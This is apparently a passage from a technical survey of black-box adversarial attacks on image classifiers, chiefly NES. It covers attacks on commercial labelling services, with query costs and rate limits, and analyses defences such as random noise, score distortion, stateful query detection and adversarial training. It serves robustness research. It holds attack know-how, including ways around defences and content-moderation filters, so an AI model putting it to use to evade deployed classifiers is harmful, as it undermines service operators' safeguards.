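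The choice of loss can matter as much as the choice of attack. Tariolle and Yger ran Square Attack on ResNet-50 with ε = 8/255 and a budget of 15,000 queries. It succeeded on 85.0% of images when it only lowered the probability of the true class, and on 98.7% when it used the margin between the true class and the strongest wrong class. That 13.7-point gain is larger than the 10.6-point gap between NES and the bandit attack without tiles on Inception-v3 under ℓ∞.

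Tariolle and Yger's explanation is that an attack that only lowers the probability of the true class drifts among the wrong classes instead of moving toward one of them. They tried to correct this by switching early in the attack to targeting the most probable wrong class, which raised Square Attack's success rate in the same test to 98.0%. The switch didn't help the bandit attack, whose average success rate was 37% without it and 34% with it. NES estimates gradients in a similar way, so the switch might not help it either, but Tariolle and Yger did not test it.

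## Tests on commercial image services

Most of the experiments so far used networks that researchers ran themselves, so queries were free and scores had full precision. In December 2017, Ilyas and colleagues also attacked a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision's general labelling tool, which takes an image and returns up to ten labels with scores.

### Two demonstrations on Google Cloud Vision

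The untargeted demonstration used a photograph of a rifle, which the service labelled with several related terms, including "weapon" and "firearm". Because lowering the score of one label could have left the others in place, Ilyas and colleagues used NES to lower the highest score among all labels similar in meaning to "gun". With ε = 0.1, the service no longer returned the original label for the altered image.

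The targeted demonstration used a photograph of skiers, which the service labelled "skiing" and "ski". The target label was "dog". The service hadn't returned it for this photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used their top-k attack, starting from a photograph of a dog. The final image looked like the skiers, but the service labelled it "Dog" at 91% and "Dog Like Mammal" at 87%. Most of the other labels, such as "Snow" at 84% and "Winter" at 67%, still fitted the original scene.

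The bound of 0.1 is twice the bound used in most of the laboratory tests. It allows each colour value in an ordinary image file to change by up to 25 levels out of 255.

The two pictures show that the attack could work on a large commercial classifier whose design and training data the attacker didn't know. Ilyas and colleagues show only one picture of each kind and don't report how many they tried or how many queries each took, so the success rate is unknown. Even if the dog picture was the only attempt, one success in one trial is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Both results are from 2017 and 2018, and Google may have changed the network since.

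Earlier attacks on commercial services had faced easier conditions or succeeded less often. Ilyas and colleagues point out that the substitute-network attacks of 2016 and 2017 used a different Google service, the Cloud Prediction API, which trains a classifier on the customer's own data. In those attacks, the researchers had trained the classifier on small datasets such as MNIST, and the attack was untargeted. In the 2016 transfer study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, only 18% of the targeted examples worked on Clarifai's service, although the attack needed no queries to it.

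Bhagoji and colleagues reported another early attack on Clarifai in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They attacked a content-moderation classifier, which has far fewer classes than Google's labelling service. They also estimated gradients from class probabilities, but they measured slopes for groups of pixels instead of along random directions.

### What made the service harder than a laboratory network

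Google's labelling service had several thousand labels, and Google didn't publish the list, so an attacker couldn't choose a target from a known set of classes, as was possible in the ImageNet experiments. The attacker instead had to find a picture that the service already gave the wanted label.

The scores weren't probabilities either, since the nine scores for the dog picture add up to 634%. NES can still work with such scores, because it only needs a number that rises as the picture gets closer to the target. If the score is a smooth, increasing function of a hidden probability, its gradient points in the same direction as the probability's gradient and so has the same signs. But an attacker can't use these scores to work out how much probability the unlisted classes share, as they could with true probabilities, which add up to 1.

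The length of the list also varied from picture to picture, by a rule that Google didn't publish. The target label could therefore disappear unpredictably, even between the two queries of a mirrored pair, leaving the attacker with no difference to measure.

### Prices and rate limits

The table applies two prices and two rate limits to the median query counts that Ilyas and colleagues reported for targeted attacks on Inception-v3. Clarifai charged the higher price, $2.40 per thousand queries, in 2018. *From Head to Tail* (2025) gives the lower price, $1 per thousand, as the minimum for commercial face recognition. The rate limits are those of Microsoft's Azure Face, which *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports as 20 calls a minute on the free tier and 10 a second by default on paid tiers.

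| What the attacker sees | Median queries | At $2.40 per 1,000 | At $1 per 1,000 | At 20 a minute | At 10 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 11,550 | $28 | $12 | 9.6 hours | 19 minutes |
| Top label and its score | 49,624 | $119 | $50 | 41 hours | 83 minutes |
| Top label only | 2.7 million | $6,480 | $2,700 | 94 days | 75 hours |

The cost of queries is a minor obstacle when the service returns scores, at least for someone attacking a few pictures, but a serious one when it returns only a label. A hard picture can also cost far more than the median. These estimates are rough because attacking a commercial service may take more or fewer queries than attacking Inception-v3 did.

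Some services allow faster access. Amazon Rekognition accepts 25 to 100 calls a second for tasks such as face detection, depending on the region. At 100 calls a second, 2.7 million queries would take seven and a half hours.

### How rounding limits the noise scale

An attacker can make σ very small on a laboratory network, but a commercial service requires a larger value. The noise must still be present when the image reaches the network, and it must detectably change the scores the service returns.

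The attacker first loses some of the noise when saving the picture as an 8-bit file, because rounding removes any noise smaller than half a grey level. The table shows the effect on Gaussian noise for a picture whose pixel values start as whole grey levels. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the intended noise and the noise left in the file.

| σ | Size in grey levels | Values that change | Cosine similarity |
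|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.13 | 0.009% | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 5% | 0.52 |
| 0.002 | 0.51 | 33% | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 84% | 0.99 |

At σ = 0.001, the noise that remains in the file no longer matches the directions that the attacker uses in the NES formula. The cosine between the gradient estimate and the true gradient falls by the same factor, 0.52, and making up for that takes about 3.7 times as many queries. At σ = 0.0005, only about 24 of the 268,203 values change. At σ = 0.0001, none do, so the attacker submits the same file for both queries in a mirrored pair.

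Rounding is a bigger problem for one-sided SPSA. SPSA changes every pixel value by exactly σ, so if σ is below about 0.002, saving the image as an 8-bit file removes all of the noise. One-sided SPSA mostly failed at σ = 0.01 in Jamie Hayes's tests, whereas mirrored NES worked well at that value, where rounding does little harm.

JPEG compression rounds more coarsely. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, converts each block into a set of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. If the step for a pattern is 10 grey levels and the strength starts on a multiple of 10, σ has to be ten times as large, 0.01 instead of 0.001, for the noise to survive as often as it does in an uncompressed 8-bit file. The steps are usually larger for fine detail, so compression removes more of the noise that varies from pixel to pixel.

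Resizing weakens the noise by averaging it. If a service shrinks a picture by averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels into one, each new value combines 16 independent noise values, so the noise falls to a quarter of its original size. The attacker would need a σ four times as large to get the same difference in scores.

Rounding the scores also sets a lower limit on σ. In the earlier example with equal slopes, most mirrored pairs had identical scores at σ = 0.001 after rounding to two decimals. The typical difference reaches one rounding step only at σ ≈ 0.01, close to the 0.017 that the formula for the best σ gives.

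These limits narrow the usable range of σ but don't eliminate it, because NES has worked in the laboratory with σ = 0.01 and above. Much coarser scores could eliminate it. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) describes a commercial filter for adult content that returns only a whole number from 1 to 5. Small noise would rarely change that number, so an attacker would learn little more from it than from labels alone. The paper's tests on this filter used a label-only attack on 200 pictures.

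### Later tests on commercial services

Researchers have since measured success rates on commercial services, but with newer attacks than NES. The most detailed recent results come from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. They tested an earlier method called ADBA and their own, DPAttack, on four image-labelling services. Both attacks are untargeted and label-only. The table gives success rates and the mean number of queries per successful attack. The DPAttack results are for the version that adapts to each picture.

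| Service | ADBA, ε = 0.05 | DPAttack, ε = 0.05 | ADBA, ε = 0.1 | DPAttack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83%; 105 | 100%; 20 | 99%; 70 | 100%; 16 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53%; 28 | 100%; 19 | 68%; 26 | 100%; 16 |
| Tencent | 33%; 26 | 75%; 20 | 56%; 35 | 97%; 16 |
| Baidu | 65%; 26 | 90%; 20 | 80%; 27 | 99%; 16 |

Twenty queries are far too few to estimate a gradient. DPAttack instead starts with a pattern of positive and negative changes based on the picture's mix of coarse and fine detail. It then flips the signs of parts of the pattern to find flips that change the label with a smaller perturbation. Choosing the scale of the pattern takes about 15 queries on ordinary networks, so in many cases the starting pattern must have been nearly enough by itself. Rounding hardly affects the changes because they are many grey levels in size.

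The results are weaker evidence than they appear from the percentages. Jun Liu and colleagues generally used 200 pictures per test, which would give some rates ending in .5%. All the rates for the services are whole numbers, so the team may have used only 100 pictures there or rounded the results. They compared their attack with only one other because queries were expensive.

An untargeted success on a labelling service may also mean little, because many labels overlap, such as "Dog" and "Dog Like Mammal". A slight change in the scores can put a different but equally suitable label first. This could help explain why DPAttack did so well on the services, even though it fooled ResNet-50 on only 55% of pictures at ε = 0.05 with a cap of 50 queries. Ilyas and colleagues used a stricter test in the rifle demonstration, where the attack had to lower every label similar to "gun".

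The services can mislabel even unmodified pictures. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025), such pictures counted as correctly labelled in 81.3% of cases on Alibaba's service, 64.3% on Huawei's, 48.5% on Baidu's and 47.0% on Tencent's. If a test counted every wrong label as a success, an attack that did nothing would succeed 53% of the time on Tencent's service. ADBA's success rate on the same company's service was only 33%, so Jun Liu and colleagues probably left out pictures that were mislabelled from the start or matched labels more generously.

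Substitute networks also help on commercial services. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Transferability of White-box Perturbations* a success rate of about 90% on four services, with an average of 200 queries. *DP-TRAE* (2025) starts from a perturbation computed on a network the attacker controls, then refines it with queries to Baidu's object-recognition service. The attack changed the top three categories for 92% of 50 pictures. With so few pictures, the true rate could plausibly be from about 81% to 97%.

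Success rates mean less without a limit on how far the picture may change. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) reports that attacks based on image processing succeeded in about 100% of cases across services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Alibaba. *GreedyPixel* (2025) changed fewer than 50 pixels per picture, with no limit on how much each pixel could change, and used at most 400 queries per picture on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition. In the published examples, the score for the correct class fell, sometimes to zero, but these are individual pictures without a success rate.

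Targeted tests are rarer. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) describes one on Clarifai's celebrity-recognition service, which distinguishes more than 10,000 people. The attack used an image generator to alter faces without limiting how much each pixel could change. It needed about 20,000 queries, which would cost around $48 at Clarifai's 2018 price. The researchers had Clarifai's permission and ran the attack on five random pairs of celebrities. They found the service harder to fool than the face-recognition network they had trained themselves.

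## Tests against defended classifiers

Rounding, compression and short lists of labels on commercial services hinder NES unintentionally, but a defender can also interfere on purpose. NES relies on small differences between the scores of nearly identical pictures, so a defender can add random noise to obscure those differences, alter the scores to make the differences misleading, or detect the stream of similar pictures and stop answering. Adversarial training instead retrains the network so that small changes to a picture have less effect, without hiding anything from the attacker.

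### Random noise

The simplest defence adds fresh Gaussian noise to every picture before the network classifies it. Qin and colleagues proposed this in 2021 as Random Noise Defense, and Byun and colleagues argued in 2022 that even a little noise disrupts most query-based attacks.

Write ν for the standard deviation of the defender's noise. The two copies in a mirrored pair get different noise, which shifts each score by about ν‖g‖ if the loss is nearly linear. The two shifts are independent, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't cancel them. After the attacker divides by 2σ, the error in the measured slope has a typical size of

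ν‖g‖ / (√2 · σ),

while the slope itself is typically about ‖g‖. With σ = 0.001 and ν = 0.01, the error is seven times as large as the slope. Averaging over more pairs reduces it, but the attacker needs 1 + ν²/(2σ²) times as many queries for the same cosine similarity:

| Attacker's σ | ν = 0.01 | ν = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 51 times | 201 times |
| 0.005 | 3 times | 9 times |
| 0.01 | 1.5 times | 3 times |

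The defence therefore depends on the attacker using a small σ. In Hayes's tests, mirrored NES did slightly better with σ = 0.01 than with σ = 0.001, so an attacker may lose nothing by choosing the larger value. The defender can add more noise, but the network then mislabels more ordinary pictures.

*Random Logit Scaling* reports results for NES against this defence on four networks, with 1,000 pictures each, ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives the success rate and the mean number of queries for successful attacks. The last column gives the percentage points of accuracy lost on unattacked pictures at the two noise levels.

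| Network | No defence | ν = 0.01 | ν = 0.02 | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 99.5%; 347 | 96.3%; 528 | 88.4%; 927 | 0.8; 3.4 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 99.0%; 548 | 97.5%; 772 | 88.8%; 1,239 | 0.1; 0.5 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 100%; 395 | 100%; 551 | 78.3%; 930 | 1.1; 4.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 99.3%; 1,406 | 97.0%; 2,092 | 83.8%; 2,998 | 0.9; 2.1 |

On ResNet-18, for example, the stronger noise lowered accuracy from 95.5% to about 92.1%, and NES still succeeded on 88% of pictures. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tested noise of 0.02 on three other ImageNet networks. The noise made each network mislabel between 2.5% and 4.3% of the pictures it had labelled correctly.

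Successful attacks took about 1.4 to 1.5 times as many queries at ν = 0.01, and 2.1 to 2.7 times as many at 0.02. These increases are close to those in the bottom row of the first table. The published settings don't include σ, but 0.001 seems unlikely, because a 51-fold increase would have pushed most of the ImageNet attacks past the query cap. The means also understate the true increase, because they exclude images on which the attack ran out of queries.

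A defender can instead add noise later in the computation. Noise on the scores with standard deviation s causes an error of s/(√2 · σ) in the measured slope. This error is the same however steep the loss is, so the noise protects best where the loss is flat. On ResNet-50, noise on the logits reduced NES's success rate to 78.4% and lowered the network's accuracy by 2.2 points. Noise on the network's internal features reduced the success rate to 79.6% and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, but the defender has to tune the amount of noise for each network.

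NES succeeded against these defences more often than most newer attacks did. With noise of 0.02 added to ResNet-50's inputs, it succeeded on 83.8% of pictures, compared with 75.5% for Square Attack, 53.3% for the bandit attack and 52.2% for SignHunter. The main comparisons covered four networks and six defence settings, and NES had the highest success rate of the five attacks in 20 of the 24 combinations.

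The likely reason is that NES averages many samples per step (60 on ImageNet), and later steps can correct earlier mistakes. SignHunter and Square Attack decide whether to keep a change by comparing two scores, so one unlucky draw of noise can make them keep a bad change or discard a good one. An attacker using NES also has no reason to repeat a query to average out the defender's noise, because sampling new directions reduces that noise just as much and also reduces the error from choosing directions at random.

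### Reversing the slope

Noise averages to zero, so an attacker can remove it with enough queries. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence from 2022, instead changes the scores by a fixed rule. The rule acts on the margin, the top class's score minus the next highest score. An untargeted attacker tries to push the margin below zero.

The first version of AAA divides the range of margins into intervals of length 6 and reverses the slope inside each one. It reports a true margin of 4 as 2, and a true margin of 3 as 3. An attacker who gets closer to success therefore sees the reported margin rise and turns back. But an attacker who knows the rule can try to raise the reported margin instead. To prevent this, a second version uses a wavy curve with both rising and falling stretches.

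In 2026, two groups independently found that an attacker can get past the wavy version by switching between lowering and raising the margin whenever progress stalls. In *Random Logit Scaling*, this increased Square Attack's success rate on ResNet-18 from 45.8% to 81.4%. Fu and colleagues argue that any smooth curve has this weakness, because the attacker can follow each stretch in whichever direction works.

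### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues therefore broke the curve into pieces. Their defence, published in February 2026, also uses intervals of length 6, but cuts each into narrow bands that alternate between two rules. For a true margin L between 0 and 6, the reported margin is either 1.8 + 0.7L or 1.8 − 0.3L, depending on the band. If the true margin falls steadily, the reported one jumps about:

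| True margin | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported margin | 0.60 | 4.53 | 0.66 | 4.39 |

An attack that keeps only improvements gets stuck at the first value, because every smaller true margin in the same interval gives a reading above 0.60 and the attacker rejects it. The attack can escape only with a change large enough to reach the next interval or change the label.

Fu and colleagues ran Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the networks had labelled correctly, with ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries. They also tried three adapted versions of the attack. One switched direction after a stall, one accepted worse pictures half the time, and one used simulated annealing, which accepts worse pictures with a probability that falls over time. The table gives the percentage of pictures that kept their correct label, and "Worst" is the lowest result from the four versions.

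| Network | No defence, standard | Input noise of 0.02, worst | Wavy AAA, worst | Dashed Line, standard | Dashed Line, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6 | 53.1 | 36.8 | 72.3 | 60.9 |
| RegNet-Y 1.6GF | 3.1 | 53.8 | 41.5 | 76.4 | 66.3 |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1 | 73.0 | 56.3 | 91.0 | 81.4 |

The "worst" results for Dashed Line Defense all come from simulated annealing, which is a weak attack. On an undefended WideResNet-50, it left 58.1% of pictures correctly labelled, and the defence raised this only to 60.9%. Fu and colleagues call this an equilibrium between the best attack and the best defence, but that holds only for the four attacks they tried. An attack that accepts worse pictures but loses less strength by doing so could do considerably better.

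The defense also did worse in the tests than their theorem suggests. The theorem covers a simplified version that picks one of the two rules at random, choosing the upper one with probability p. If each step of the attack changes the true margin by less than a, and the margin starts at 6 or more, a standard attack succeeds with probability at most p raised to the power (6 − a)/a, with the exponent rounded down. With p = 0.5 and a = 0.5, this is 0.5¹¹, or about 0.05%. The standard attack succeeded on 27.7% of pictures on WideResNet-50. The theorem's assumptions probably didn't hold, because Square Attack makes large changes and some pictures may have started with smaller margins.

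The deployed defence uses fixed bands because an attacker could defeat the random version by repeating a query until both possible values appeared. Fu and colleagues estimate that this would take five queries on average when p = 0.5. It would take only three, because each query after the first has a 50% chance of returning the other value.

They did not test NES. If σ is small, both copies in a mirrored pair will usually fall in the same band, so the estimate points the right way in some bands and the wrong way in others. An attack with short steps would then get stuck near an edge between two bands. Longer steps could cross several bands at once, but nobody has measured how often that would get the attack unstuck.

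### Random Logit Scaling

The defence in *Random Logit Scaling* (July 2026) multiplies all the logits by a random positive number m and draws a new m for every query. This changes the confidence but keeps the classes in the same order, so the label never changes. If two classes have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the service returns 55% and 45% with m = 0.5, and 98% and 2% with m = 10.

Mirrored pairs normally cancel the large constant in the two outputs, but here the constant remains because the service multiplies the outputs by different numbers, m₁ and m₂. If L is the true margin in logits, the difference between the two outputs contains the term (m₁ − m₂)L. When m₁ and m₂ are drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 10, the typical size of this term is 3.9L, far larger than the change the attacker is trying to measure.

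Two features of the defence still help NES. The average of m is positive, so the error averages out and the estimate points in the right direction. The error also shrinks with L, so protection is weakest for images that are already close to changing label.

The table gives NES's success rates, with the same pictures, bound and cap as in the noise tests. The defence lost no accuracy.

| Network | No defence | m from 0.5 to 10 | m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
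|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.5% | 79.4% | 73.0% |
| VGG-16 | 99.0% | 55.1% | 47.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.3% | 57.8% | 56.9% |

These are the best results against NES for three of the four networks, but NES still worked on about half the pictures or more. Other attacks' success rates fell further. With the wider range of m, SignHunter's rate on ResNet-50 fell from 100% to 21.4%, and the bandit attack's from 99.6% to 27.5%.

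Square Attack still succeeded on 48.5% of pictures there, with a mean of 14 queries per success. Scores from so few queries provide little information to guide the attack, so most of these pictures probably changed label after a few large random changes. Disguising the scores cannot prevent this. The success rate rises with the perturbation bound, reaching 86.9% at ε = 0.1, the bound in the Google Cloud Vision demonstrations.

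The team also tested an attacker who knew about the defence, repeated each query and averaged the answers. Against ResNet-18 with m between 0.5 and 10, Square Attack's success rate rose from 40.5% with single queries to 55.5% with ten repeats and 74.1% with 100. The first two tests limited the attack to 1,000 rounds, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Averaging worked even better against input noise of 0.01, where 25 repeats gave a success rate of 97.0%. The team did not test an adapted version of NES.

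Changing the scores makes them less reliable for honest users. On ResNet-18, the expected calibration error, which measures how far a network's confidence differs from its accuracy, rose from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%. The team advises against using the defence where confidence matters, unless the owner corrects for this or chooses the range of m carefully.

### Gradient Confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026), by members of the same university laboratory, describes another approach, which uses the network's own gradients to choose misleading scores. For each query, the defence calculates how every logit responds to every pixel. It then searches for a nearby set of probabilities whose margin would respond to the pixels as differently as possible from the true margin, and returns those instead. The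 top label stays the same. The same picture always gets the same answer, so an attacker learns nothing by repeating a query.

The tests used untargeted attacks on 1,000 pictures per dataset, with ε = 0.05 and a cap of 1,000 queries. The table gives success rates.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 99.4% | 30.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SignHunter | 99.0% | 14.5% |
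| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Bandit | 98.0% | 28.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Bandit | 87.1% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Square Attack | 97.9% | 33.8% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Bandit | 76.5% | 21.9% |

To simulate adaptive attackers, Javeri and colleagues tried two variants of Square Attack on ViT-B/16, one that repeats each query ten times and one that switches direction. They report the higher of the two success rates for each defence, which was 30.1% against Gradient Confusion, 36.2% against Random Logit Scaling and 40.5% against wavy AAA. But ordinary Square Attack had already reached 33.8% against Gradient Confusion on that network, and an attacker would use whichever version works best. That reduces Gradient Confusion's lead over Random Logit Scaling to 2.4 points, which is too small to be sure of with 1,000 pictures. Repeating queries is also not a serious test of a defence that always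 gives the same answer, because it wastes nine queries in ten.

None of the attacks used NES, and there is some reason to expect it to do better. On ten ImageNet pictures, the angle between the true gradient and the misleading gradient ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, with many values near 50°. A direction 50° off still has a cosine of 0.64 with the true gradient. A 25-pair NES estimate for Inception-v3 is 89.4° off, and the attack still works, so an extra error of about 50° should slow the attack without stopping it. But this extra error would persist from step to step, so it would not cancel as random errors do.

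Javeri and colleagues' theorem doesn't prove their claim that the defence slows attacks that estimate gradients. It gives an upper limit on the size of the gradient after a given number of steps. The defence can raise this limit, but the gradient may stay far below it. Fu and colleagues make the same objection to the theory behind Random Noise Defense. Javeri and colleagues' argument also needs the misleading gradient to be more than 90° from the true one, and the measured angles were smaller.

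Their second theorem, about attacks that keep or reject one change at a time, fits the evidence better. For very small steps, the probability that such an attack makes the wrong decision is at least the angle divided by 180°. At 50°, that is at least about 28%.

The defence adds about 15% to the computing time and changes the probabilities more than rival defences do. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the total absolute change in the probabilities averaged 0.58, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling and 0.11 for input noise. The 0.58 average exceeds the limit of 0.5 that Javeri and colleagues set, perhaps because the defence rescales the probabilities after the search.

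Dashed Line Defense, Random Logit Scaling and Gradient Confusion share a larger weakness. They never change the label, so a label-only attack gets the same answers as it would from the undefended classifier. In the earlier comparison on an undefended ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median untargeted change was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, well within a bound of 0.05. An attacker with that many queries could ignore the scores and still succeed on more than half the pictures.

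### Detecting the queries

A service can also look at a customer's queries together. NES is easy to spot this way because it sends many noisy copies of one picture. With σ = 0.001, a noisy copy for Inception-v3 is only 0.52 from the current picture in straight-line distance, while two unrelated photographs whose values typically differ by 0.3 are about 155 apart. Under a bound of 0.05, the current picture never moves more than 25.9 from the original, so even the first and last queries of a long attack resemble each other.

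Chen, Carlini and Wagner built a detector on this principle in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. It stores each customer's queries and raises an alarm when new ones are too similar to earlier ones. The later system Blacklight compares compact fingerprints of the images, which makes searching past queries much faster. Its developers reported that it detected all the attacks they tried, often after only a handful of queries. Attackers who adapted to these detectors have since evaded both.

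Detection can still make other defences more useful. If noise forces an attacker to send three times as many queries, the service has three times as many chances to notice the attack. Fu and colleagues point out that detection pushes attackers towards methods that need few queries, even if those methods take longer to run. NES sends dozens of similar queries per step, so it is poorly suited to this setting.

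### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is meant to remove the vulnerability itself. It trains the network to have a low loss on the worst picture within ε of each training picture, not just on the training picture. Mądry and colleagues used PGD to approximate this worst picture at every training step, then updated the weights on it.

This makes the slopes less useful to the attacker, though it doesn't make NES's estimates of their direction less accurate. To first order, halving every slope hinders an attack as much as halving ε does. If the largest possible rise in F no longer changes the label, extra queries don't help.

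Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust, but only partially. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept about 46% accuracy under PGD, compared with less than 4% for the same network with ordinary training. Accuracy on unattacked images fell from about 95% to 87%. Training is also much slower, because seven PGD steps per update require roughly eight times the computation. Fu and colleagues add that the protection often transfers poorly to types of attack not used in training.

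### Using NES to test a defence

Someone testing a defence usually has the network's weights and can run PGD. NES is still useful because PGD can fail even when the network is not robust. A defence may make the exact gradient zero, random or misleading without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to a whole grey level before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to step in. NES compares the classifier's outputs for images some distance apart, so at σ = 0.01 its noise survives the rounding and the attack works much as before. If NES fools a network that PGD could not, the defence was hiding the gradient.

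Uesato and colleagues made this a standard check with their 2018 paper, *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They used SPSA, a close relative of NES whose noise values are all +1 or −1, to reduce the accuracy of several recently published defences to near zero. Their batches of 8,192 queries would give a cosine of about 0.12 between the estimated and true gradients for Inception-v3, and about 0.76 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values.

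However, a defence that withstands NES may still be weak. To compare network designs, Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024), in *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, ran NES and PGD on six undefended networks trained on a small subset of ImageNet, with ε = 8/255. NES did not change any network's accuracy, which ranged from 72.8% to 79.8% on unattacked pictures, while PGD reduced every network's accuracy to 0.8% or less. They explain that they lacked the computing power to run NES in full.

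Even when an NES attack runs to completion, it can make a classifier look more robust than it is. On MNIST, one convolutional network kept 66.1% accuracy under NES, 29.9% under PGD and 14.8% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. NES may have needed more queries, a different step size or more samples per step, but we can't tell which from its failures alone.

In a few cases NES found adversarial images that PGD had missed. A large fully connected network kept 1.6% accuracy on MNIST under PGD and 0% under NES. Alter and colleagues suggest that NES estimates gradients more accurately on this design. Another possible explanation is the noise scale of 0.0625, about 16 grey levels. It averages the slope over a wide area, which may carry the attack past small irregularities that trap PGD. On the same network, Square Attack failed on 24.2% of images and SimBA on 38.8%, so the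 result also depends heavily on the choice of gradient-free attack.

NES also can't expose every kind of masking. If a defence makes the network so confident that it returns exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, both copies in a mirrored pair get the same scores and the estimated gradient is zero. A label-only attack such as HopSkipJump doesn't need the scores, so it would still find the border.
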